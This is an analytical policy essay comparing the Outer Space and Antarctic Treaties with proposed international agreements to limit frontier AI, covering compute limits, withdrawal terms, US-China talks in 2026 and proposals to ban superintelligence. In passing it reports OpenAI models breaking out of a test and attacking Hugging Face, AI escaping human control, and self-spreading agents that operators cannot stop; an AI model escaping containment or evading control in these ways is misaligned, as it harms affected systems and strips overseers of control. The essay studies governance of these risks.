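Unlike the space treaty, the Antarctic Treaty provided for regular meetings. The first took place in 1961, and they are now annual. Only states that do substantial research in Antarctica, currently 29, have a vote. They adopt measures by consensus, and a measure becomes binding once all of them have approved it.

The Antarctic Treaty states have supplemented the original treaty with later agreements. They agreed on a convention on seals in 1972 and another on marine life in 1980. In 1988 they adopted rules for mining, but Australia and France came to oppose them. The states then negotiated an environmental protocol, signed in 1991, which bans mining. COPUOS produced the Moon Agreement in the same period, but the space powers did not join it.

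Regular meetings probably explain part of the difference. When the mining rules failed, the same governments already had a place to negotiate an alternative. Limiting the vote to active states also kept the group small and included the countries whose conduct mattered most. A similar rule for space would answer the objection that countries without satellites could block Sandler's conference, but those countries would have good reason to resent losing their vote.

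The stakes were lower in Antarctica, however, because no one was mining there and the treaty had already demilitarised the continent. Satellites have military and commercial uses, so a rule about them is more likely to harm someone's interests. Consensus can also fail in Antarctica over fairly small matters, as it did in 2022 when China blocked a plan to give emperor penguins special protection.

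The Antarctic Treaty system has a tacit approval procedure, which the Outer Space Treaty lacks. Under the Antarctic environmental protocol, a management plan for a protected area normally takes effect 90 days after the meeting that adopts it, unless a government objects. Officials therefore don't have to wait for dozens of governments to send in their approval.

### Revising the limits in an AI agreement

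The Outer Space Treaty has lasted for decades without amendment partly because its main bans don't depend on technical details. A nuclear weapon in orbit is as easy to recognise in principle now as it was in 1967. A limit on AI training would become outdated much faster. Scher and colleagues' draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that required 8 × 10²⁴ operations when the agreement was signed could be trained legally three years later.

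An AI agreement would therefore need a body that could change its numerical limits without a new treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a better model than Article XV. A two-thirds vote, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, can tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. The change binds all parties about six months later, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state may refuse.

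An AI agreement could divide decisions in the same way. The body could lower the limit on training compute, but a new kind of restriction, such as a ban on certain research, would need each government's approval. Six months may be too long to wait if researchers discover a much more efficient training method. For such cases, the agreement could let the body lower the limit immediately for, say, 90 days while governments decide whether to keep the change.

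The United States and China would probably refuse to let other countries outvote them on something this valuable. Suppose each had a veto. If a disagreement left the limit unchanged, the limit would in effect loosen as algorithms improved, which would favor whichever country wanted to go faster. The agreement could instead lower the limit automatically each year unless both countries voted to keep it, so that the country wanting a looser limit would have to persuade the other.

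### Settling disputes about AI

Article IX would be a poor model for disputes about a training run. It lets the state with the most reason to avoid consultation decide whether to consult, and a run lasting a few months could be over before diplomats had agreed on a meeting. An AI agreement should specify what triggers consultation, such as any run above a certain size, and how many days a government has to respond.

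If the answer didn't satisfy the other side, a standing panel of engineers could inspect the data centre and report within a few weeks. The panel should be able to work even if the accused government appointed no one to it, as a claims commission can under the Liability Convention. It might also need the power to suspend the run, because a finding that a model was illegal would come too late if someone had already copied it.

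That power would be open to abuse. A country could accuse a rival simply to delay its work or see inside its data centres. The agreement could limit each suspension to a few weeks and make a government pay for the lost computing time if its accusation had no reasonable basis. Even then, the panel could only establish the facts. Other parties would have to enforce its findings, for instance by refusing to sell chips to the violator.

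### Leaving an AI agreement

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a limit on training compute should end and examines the exit terms of earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of these agreements specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

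Finke recommends that an AI agreement have an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. These conditions would have to address AI systems escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties couldn't agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The restrictions would apply from the start, so governments would not need to settle beforehand what counts as safe.

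Finke recognises that developers who expected the limit to lapse on the fixed date could spend the last year preparing to rush ahead. His plan also favours a government that wants to escape the limit, since it could reject every proposed condition and extension and wait for the limit to lapse. A safer default would keep the limit in force until the parties agreed to raise it, though fewer governments might sign on those terms.

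A party could also withdraw early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke includes this clause in case a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up with the members, which he assumes are China and the NATO countries. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period might let the outsider overtake members that were still bound. If there were no such outsider, he would leave the withdrawal clause out.

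Four months' notice of withdrawal may be too short when the danger comes from a member. A government could build large data centres, supposedly to run existing models, then give notice and start a training run above the treaty's limit four months later. The fastest current plan for a one-gigawatt data centre, which would use roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, allows 12 months for construction, so a country that started building on the day of the notice could be eight months behind. That delay could matter a great deal, since Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months.

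Requiring states to give a reason for leaving a treaty would not prevent them from leaving. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed withdrawal only for extraordinary events, and the United States left it in 2002 by citing threats from terrorists and "rogue" states. North Korea gave reasons when it announced its departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many governments still don't accept that it validly left. A state can also stop complying without leaving. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, while the treaty was still in force.

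An AI agreement could require four months' notice of withdrawal if the technical body confirmed that an outsider was close to catching up, and a year or more otherwise. Inspectors would stay in the departing country's data centres until the notice ran out, and the other parties would stop selling it chips on the day it gave notice. The other parties would be free to train larger models as soon as the departing country was. A suspension would count as notice to leave. A government could still break these rules, but it would have less to gain from a sudden exit.

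## Whether AI meets the conditions that made the treaty possible

The Outer Space Treaty is a useful precedent only if AI now resembles space in the 1960s in the ways that let the superpowers agree. Verity Harding, who ran global policy at Google DeepMind and now directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge, thinks the resemblance is close enough. Her critics mostly grant that the treaty was an achievement, but they doubt that governments could repeat it for a technology that companies control and millions of people already use.

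### Harding's argument

Harding made her case in her 2020 essay and developed it in a book, *AI Needs You* (2024). It has four main premises:

1. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for space at a time at least as dangerous as the present.
2. They managed it because political leaders, above all Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson, balanced national defence with the ideal of peaceful cooperation.
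3. The treaty was short and limited, so it was ready before anyone landed on the Moon and gave later rules a foundation.
4. AI resembles space in the 1960s, because it could change the world, nobody knows how or when, and the leading states are rivals.

She concludes that governments could agree on AI too, at least on general principles, if their leaders pursued it.

Her point about dangerous times is well supported, since the treaty opened for signature a little over four years after the Cuban missile crisis and during the Vietnam War. This is good evidence against the view that rivals can never agree on a new technology, though it does not show how likely an agreement is now.

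The point about leadership is weaker. The three presidents did speak of space as a peaceful domain, but by 1963 the US government had decided that it did not want bombs in orbit, so it gave up little by renouncing them. Harding herself also says this kind of leadership is missing today, writing in the book that "we" had the technological power to lead but "neither the political will nor capacity" (quoted in Chesterman's 2026 review essay, *Silicon Sovereigns*).

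Harding also objects to treating AI as an arms race between the United States and China, and wants more attention for countries such as Britain, Canada, France and Japan. The 1966 negotiations only partly support her view. Smaller states defeated the Soviet demand on tracking stations, but the treaty could not have entered into force without both superpowers.

### The replies

Zia Khan, who heads the Rockefeller Foundation's work on technology, gave two replies in an article by Quartz, a business news site. He argued that any first set of rules would be partly wrong or soon out of date, so governments also need a rule-making body that can adjust them. He also said that algorithms are already everywhere, whereas rockets in the 1960s were not. Harding could accept the rule-making body, since she sees the treaty as a foundation to build on. The point about widespread use is harder for her to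 accept, because it is an objection to the comparison itself.

Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, thinks the most important divide in AI may be between governments and companies rather than between East and West. He compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which once controlled half of world trade and had its own army. He finds space a curious example for Harding to choose, because private interests now drive so much of it. He also calls her description of AI as "a blank sheet for global norms" an exaggeration.

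Chesterman prefers the limits on weapons of mass destruction as a precedent, since those weapons have mostly gone unused and stayed in the hands of states. But he also sees problems with the nuclear comparison, because nuclear weapons need particular materials and are hard to hide, while AI covers a wide range of techniques that are difficult to contain. Controls on advanced chips partly address this problem for training, but they would do much less to stop someone from using an existing model.

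A harsher objection is that the treaty mainly banned things that neither superpower wanted to do, as the evidence on orbital bombs suggests. If so, it shows only that rivals can give up what they do not value. Quartz praised the firmness of Article IV and contrasted it with the vague AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. On the sceptical view, the superpowers accepted firm language because they were giving up so little. Such a promise can still be useful, since it can stop two rivals from arming against an imagined threat. But if the objection holds, an AI agreement would also have to require little sacrifice, or else it would need something that the 1967 treaty lacks.

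### Five conditions of 1967

#### Few capable states

In January 1967 only the United States and the Soviet Union could send people into space, and France was the only other country to have launched a satellite on its own rocket.

The United States and China are in a similar position in frontier AI, with the Americans perhaps seven months ahead by Finke's estimate. The American lead in chips seems larger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. He thought China was probably many years behind in making its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending American export controls, so he had a reason to stress the gap. Four days earlier the Commerce Department had tightened those controls, partly because Chinese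 companies could rent chips in data centres abroad.

American allies produce much of the equipment and many of the parts needed for advanced chips. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). If Washington and Beijing ever agreed to limit training, they would need only a few other governments' cooperation to control the chip supply.

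The condition therefore holds fairly well for training the most capable models but not for using them, because a small state or a criminal group can do damage with a published model that it could not have trained.

#### Government control of the technology

In 1967 governments ran nearly all spaceflight, and the few private satellites flew on government rockets.

Companies now build almost all leading AI models. Stanford University's AI Index tracked dozens of significant models released in 2022, and industry produced all but three of them, according to Chesterman. Officials also depend on the companies to learn what the models can do. A 2026 American executive order set up reviews of models before release, but developers take part voluntarily.

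Even so, governments have more power over these companies than Chesterman's comparison with the East India Company suggests. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion article, says the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, which forced the company to disable both. Chesterman himself describes China's crackdown on its technology companies between 2020 and 2023, which reduced their value by trillions of dollars, and Alibaba's split into six businesses.

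The US government, at least, does not want to use this power for regular supervision. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) notes that a June 2026 executive order rejected "overly burdensome regulation". AI fails this condition, but a rule like Article VI, which makes states responsible for companies they do not own, could partly make up for it.

#### Low expected gain from the banned act

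In 1967 a bomb in orbit was a worse weapon than the missiles that both superpowers already had.

For AI, the expected gain depends on what the agreement would ban, and the bans most often proposed would mean giving up a lot. President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI was the greatest technological change since the Industrial Revolution and that his government would not let anyone "control or stifle" it (News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)). Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

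Governments also expect military gains. Scores of countries want a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, but the United States, Russia and Israel have resisted one, according to Common Dreams' *AI 'Must Be Governed,' Says UN Chief, Sounding Alarm Over Killer Robots* (2026). Supporters argue that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Palmer Luckey, a founder of the weapons company Anduril, says that a weapon with no intelligence is more frightening than an intelligent one.

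Persuasion argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would pursue its own objectives and that no government could use it as a tool. If that is right, the country that built it would gain nothing, but a government that expected to stay in control would expect to gain more than any country ever has.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this belief. Suppose a government assigns a value of 1 to winning the race to superintelligence, −1 to losing it to its rival, 0 to neither country building it, and −20 to a catastrophe that destroys both countries. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is the same whether one country builds it or both do, and that if both do, each is equally likely to win.

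| What happens | Value at a 1 per cent risk | Value at a 10 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country builds it | 0 | 0 |
| The government builds it alone | 0.79 | −1.1 |
| Both countries build it | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| Only the rival builds it | −1.19 | −2.9 |

At a 1 per cent risk, the government does better by building, whatever its rival does. Each side would be tempted to cheat on a ban, so the agreement would need penalties as well as inspections. At 10 per cent, the government prefers to hold back as long as its rival does too. It would still build if it thought the rival was building, so it would need a way to check, but neither side would gain by cheating first. With these values, the government's preference changes at a risk of just under 5 per cent.

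The numbers are invented, and other values would move the threshold. But the example shows why the orbital bomb was so much easier to ban. A government had little reason to build one even if its rival did, so both could accept poor verification. The example also shows that the two governments have to agree about the danger, because one that put the risk at 1 per cent would build even if the other held back.

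#### Agreement before deployment

When states signed the treaty, nobody had put a nuclear weapon in orbit or landed on the Moon.

AI is already in wide use, as are some practices that an agreement might restrict. Mail & Guardian reported that in June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of criminals and other malicious users who were using its model Claude for increasingly complex stages of cyber operations. The Israeli military has used AI to select targets for air strikes in Gaza. In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the technology firm Hugging Face over several days (Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*).

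This condition may matter less than it seems. Under the 1963 test ban, both superpowers stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after carrying out hundreds of such tests, so governments can sometimes give up something they already do. Giving up an existing practice is harder, though, because military plans and companies' customers already depend on it.

An agreement on superintelligence could still come before the technology does, but perhaps not by much. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that the danger could rise sharply in 2027 or 2028, once AI systems could do AI research themselves. The space treaty took effect almost six years after the General Assembly adopted its first principles for space. Diplomats working on AI have a year or two if Coxon is right, but they could take as long as their predecessors did if the danger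 comes a decade later than he expects.

#### A shared fear

The superpowers came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that same year an American nuclear test damaged satellites in orbit.

Chesterman wrote in January 2026 that nothing AI had done compared with Hiroshima as visible evidence of danger. That is still true, although the attack on Hugging Face gave people a concrete example to discuss. Several employees of AI companies have since said publicly how worried they are. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 per cent. His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior staff tend to be more concerned. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown.

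These people know the technology well, but they do not speak for governments, which have different fears. Mail & Guardian describes the US government as afraid that binding rules would weaken American firms while China advanced, and the Chinese government as having strategic reasons to resist rules written elsewhere. Each government mostly fears what the other might do with AI. The superpowers also feared each other in the 1960s, but both had reason to fear the weapons too, including their own.

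Many poorer countries worry more about missing out on AI. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate a UN agreement on digital technology in 2024, recalled in an interview with Mark Leon Goldberg, *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, that some governments suspected talk of safety was a way to deny them access. They feared another Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. Dwan sees more agreement on safety now. A shared fear of AI accidents seems to be growing, but in late 2026 it was still much weaker than the fear of nuclear war had been.

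### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

If the five conditions matter, the two governments should agree most easily on issues where neither gives up much, and so far they have.

During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical, but the American text calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text calls it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that the two leaders had agreed on the American term. The two governments can hold a dialogue without agreeing on a name for its subject, but a treaty that restricted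 "superintelligence" would need one definition.

Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, suggests that emergency hotlines may be the minimum common ground available, since a comprehensive agreement could take years. A hotline doesn't restrict what either country can build. It also resembles the duty to warn in Article V, which was among the easier parts of the space treaty to accept.

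In November Bessent said that the dialogue's work had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Both governments had promised a further exchange by the end of that month. It is unclear from Bessent's remarks whether officials had held a formal session.

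Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader but vaguer. Bessent referred both to "any military decisions" and to "major military actions", and a drone that picks its own target might fall under only the first.

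They made no comparable progress on anything that would require a greater sacrifice from either side. Disputes over AI chips and export controls continued, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Trump rejected international rules on the same day in Shenzhen, but reports of his words differ. A News reported that he opposed "globalist regulation", while Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House pool reports, has "robust regulation". Opposing only "globalist" regulation would leave room for a deal between two governments, while opposing any "robust" regulation would leave very little. He also called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management. A president with that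 view could defend an incident channel but would struggle to defend a limit on training.

### AI at the United Nations

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess research on AI, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military uses, so neither is a natural place to negotiate an AI equivalent of Article IV. At the dialogue's first session, in Geneva in 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres nonetheless gave much of his attention to autonomous weapons and said that international law must ban them (Common Dreams).

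Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a separate convention on inhumane weapons. The talks have lasted longer than the time between Sputnik and the Outer Space Treaty. According to Goldberg's interview with Dwan, the effort to negotiate a binding agreement recently suffered another setback. One reason is probably that several military powers want the weapons. In 1966, both leading powers wanted a treaty and were able to finish negotiating it at the UN.

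Dwan also observes that the Security Council has followed the rest of the UN on AI rather than led it. The Associated Press reported that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Council in September 2026. Any binding Council decision would need American and Chinese support.

Other governments may try to act without waiting for the United States and China. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. LaForge and Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union could together refuse market access to developers that skip safety tests and independent audits. These countries could work towards a summit in Geneva in June 2027. Control over market access gives them more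 leverage than developing countries had in 1966, when they asked for a share of the benefits of space. But it works only on companies that want foreign customers, so it would not affect a government's own military project.

### Proposals to ban superintelligence

Some campaigners want a treaty that goes much further than anything governments have discussed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published a 30-word statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser (Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development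 of AI 'superintelligence'*). Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Persuasion argues that research on controlling AI is falling far behind research on making it more capable, and that prohibition is the only option because no technical solution is in sight.

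A one-sentence ban on superintelligence would be much harder to apply than Article IV, which it resembles. Engineers know before launch whether a device is a nuclear weapon, but nobody can be sure whether a model is superintelligent until it exists, and by then the ban has failed. Governments would have to restrict something they can measure in advance, such as training compute. The text would quickly grow long, because it would need numerical limits, inspectors and a way to revise the limits.

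*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and suggests a compromise called a conditional treaty. Governments would set a compute threshold, and any developer that wanted to exceed it would have to accept audits of its models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

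The conditional treaty differs from the Future of Life Institute's statement mainly in where it places the burden of proof. The statement would bar anyone from building superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe, while the treaty would let a company go ahead unless the institutes found a reason to stop it. Governments that expect large benefits from AI would probably find the treaty's rule easier to accept, but it depends on auditors recognising a danger in time and stopping a project even if a powerful government wants it to continue.

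### What other arms-control agreements offer

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) looks for lessons for AI in five sets of security arrangements, covering nuclear inspections, American and Soviet missile cuts, chemical weapons, biological weapons and exports of sensitive goods. It stresses verification, enforcement, incentives to join and ways to keep up with new technology, all areas where the Outer Space Treaty is weak.

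Nuclear inspection shows what a standing organisation can do. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts and measures nuclear material in member states. In 1992 its inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, although they could not make the country cooperate. The agency missed a secret Iraqi nuclear programme before 1991, and governments responded by giving inspectors wider access in states that agreed to it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also offers states without nuclear weapons a share in civilian nuclear technology in return for not acquiring them. An AI agreement could similarly offer models and computing power to the governments Dwan describes, which fear that safety rules would lock them out.

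The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took more than a decade to negotiate and came into force in 1997, may be the closest parallel to governing AI, because private companies make many of the relevant chemicals for ordinary purposes. Its inspectors visit commercial plants as well as military sites, and in 2023 they confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though none ever has. Syria joined in 2013 but went on using chemical weapons, and in 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights. Investigators could still establish publicly what had happened, whereas the Outer Space Treaty has no investigators to do the same for a suspicious Russian satellite.

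The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the risk of a short ban without inspections. Like Article IV, it prohibits a class of weapon and has no system for verifying compliance. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The two bans differed mainly in that Soviet leaders wanted biological weapons but had little use for bombs in orbit.

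### Which parts could follow the 1967 pattern

A narrow ban of the 1967 kind is therefore a reasonable choice only for things that neither side much wants. The best candidate is the one Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen. A short treaty could require a human order to use nuclear weapons or to start any major military operation. Neither government seems eager to hand these decisions to a machine. That could change if AI made war so fast that human approval became a handicap, which is a reason to sign a treaty before then.

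Another candidate for a ban is an AI agent designed so that its operator cannot stop it from spreading between computers. Amodei has warned that swarms of AI agents could one day sustain highly destructive networks of hijacked machines. A government that released such an agent would risk its own banks and hospitals, much as a state that exploded a nuclear weapon in orbit would risk its own satellites. Intelligence agencies might still want a similar agent that they could switch off, so the ban would have to cover only agents without a working means of control.

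Governments could also follow the order in which space law developed, adopting principles first and detailed conventions later. They already have plenty of principles. The OECD adopted a set in 2019, UNESCO followed in 2021, and the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on regulating AI in March 2024. These texts resemble the broad parts of the 1963 declaration on space. AI has no counterpart to the other 1963 resolution, which called on states to keep one specific kind of weapon out of orbit. The Shenzhen understanding could become that counterpart if both governments published the same text and took it to the UN.

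The later steps are less certain. Conventions on rescue, liability and registration followed the Outer Space Treaty within eight years, so Sandler's remark to the Harvard Gazette that the treaty "was never built upon" is fair only for debris and traffic rules. Both superpowers sat on the committee that drafted the three conventions, and they had little to lose on the matters covered. The new US–China dialogue on AI could start in the same way, with one convention on warning each other about incidents and another on testing methods. Liability could come later, as it did for space.

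Pledging first and adding inspections later would not work for limits on AI training. If each government would limit its training only while it could see that the other was doing the same, a pledge in 2027 with inspections starting in 2032 would leave both suspicious for five years, with a reason to keep building. Negotiators would have to include inspections in the first agreement, even though this would make it longer than the 1967 treaty and slower to negotiate.
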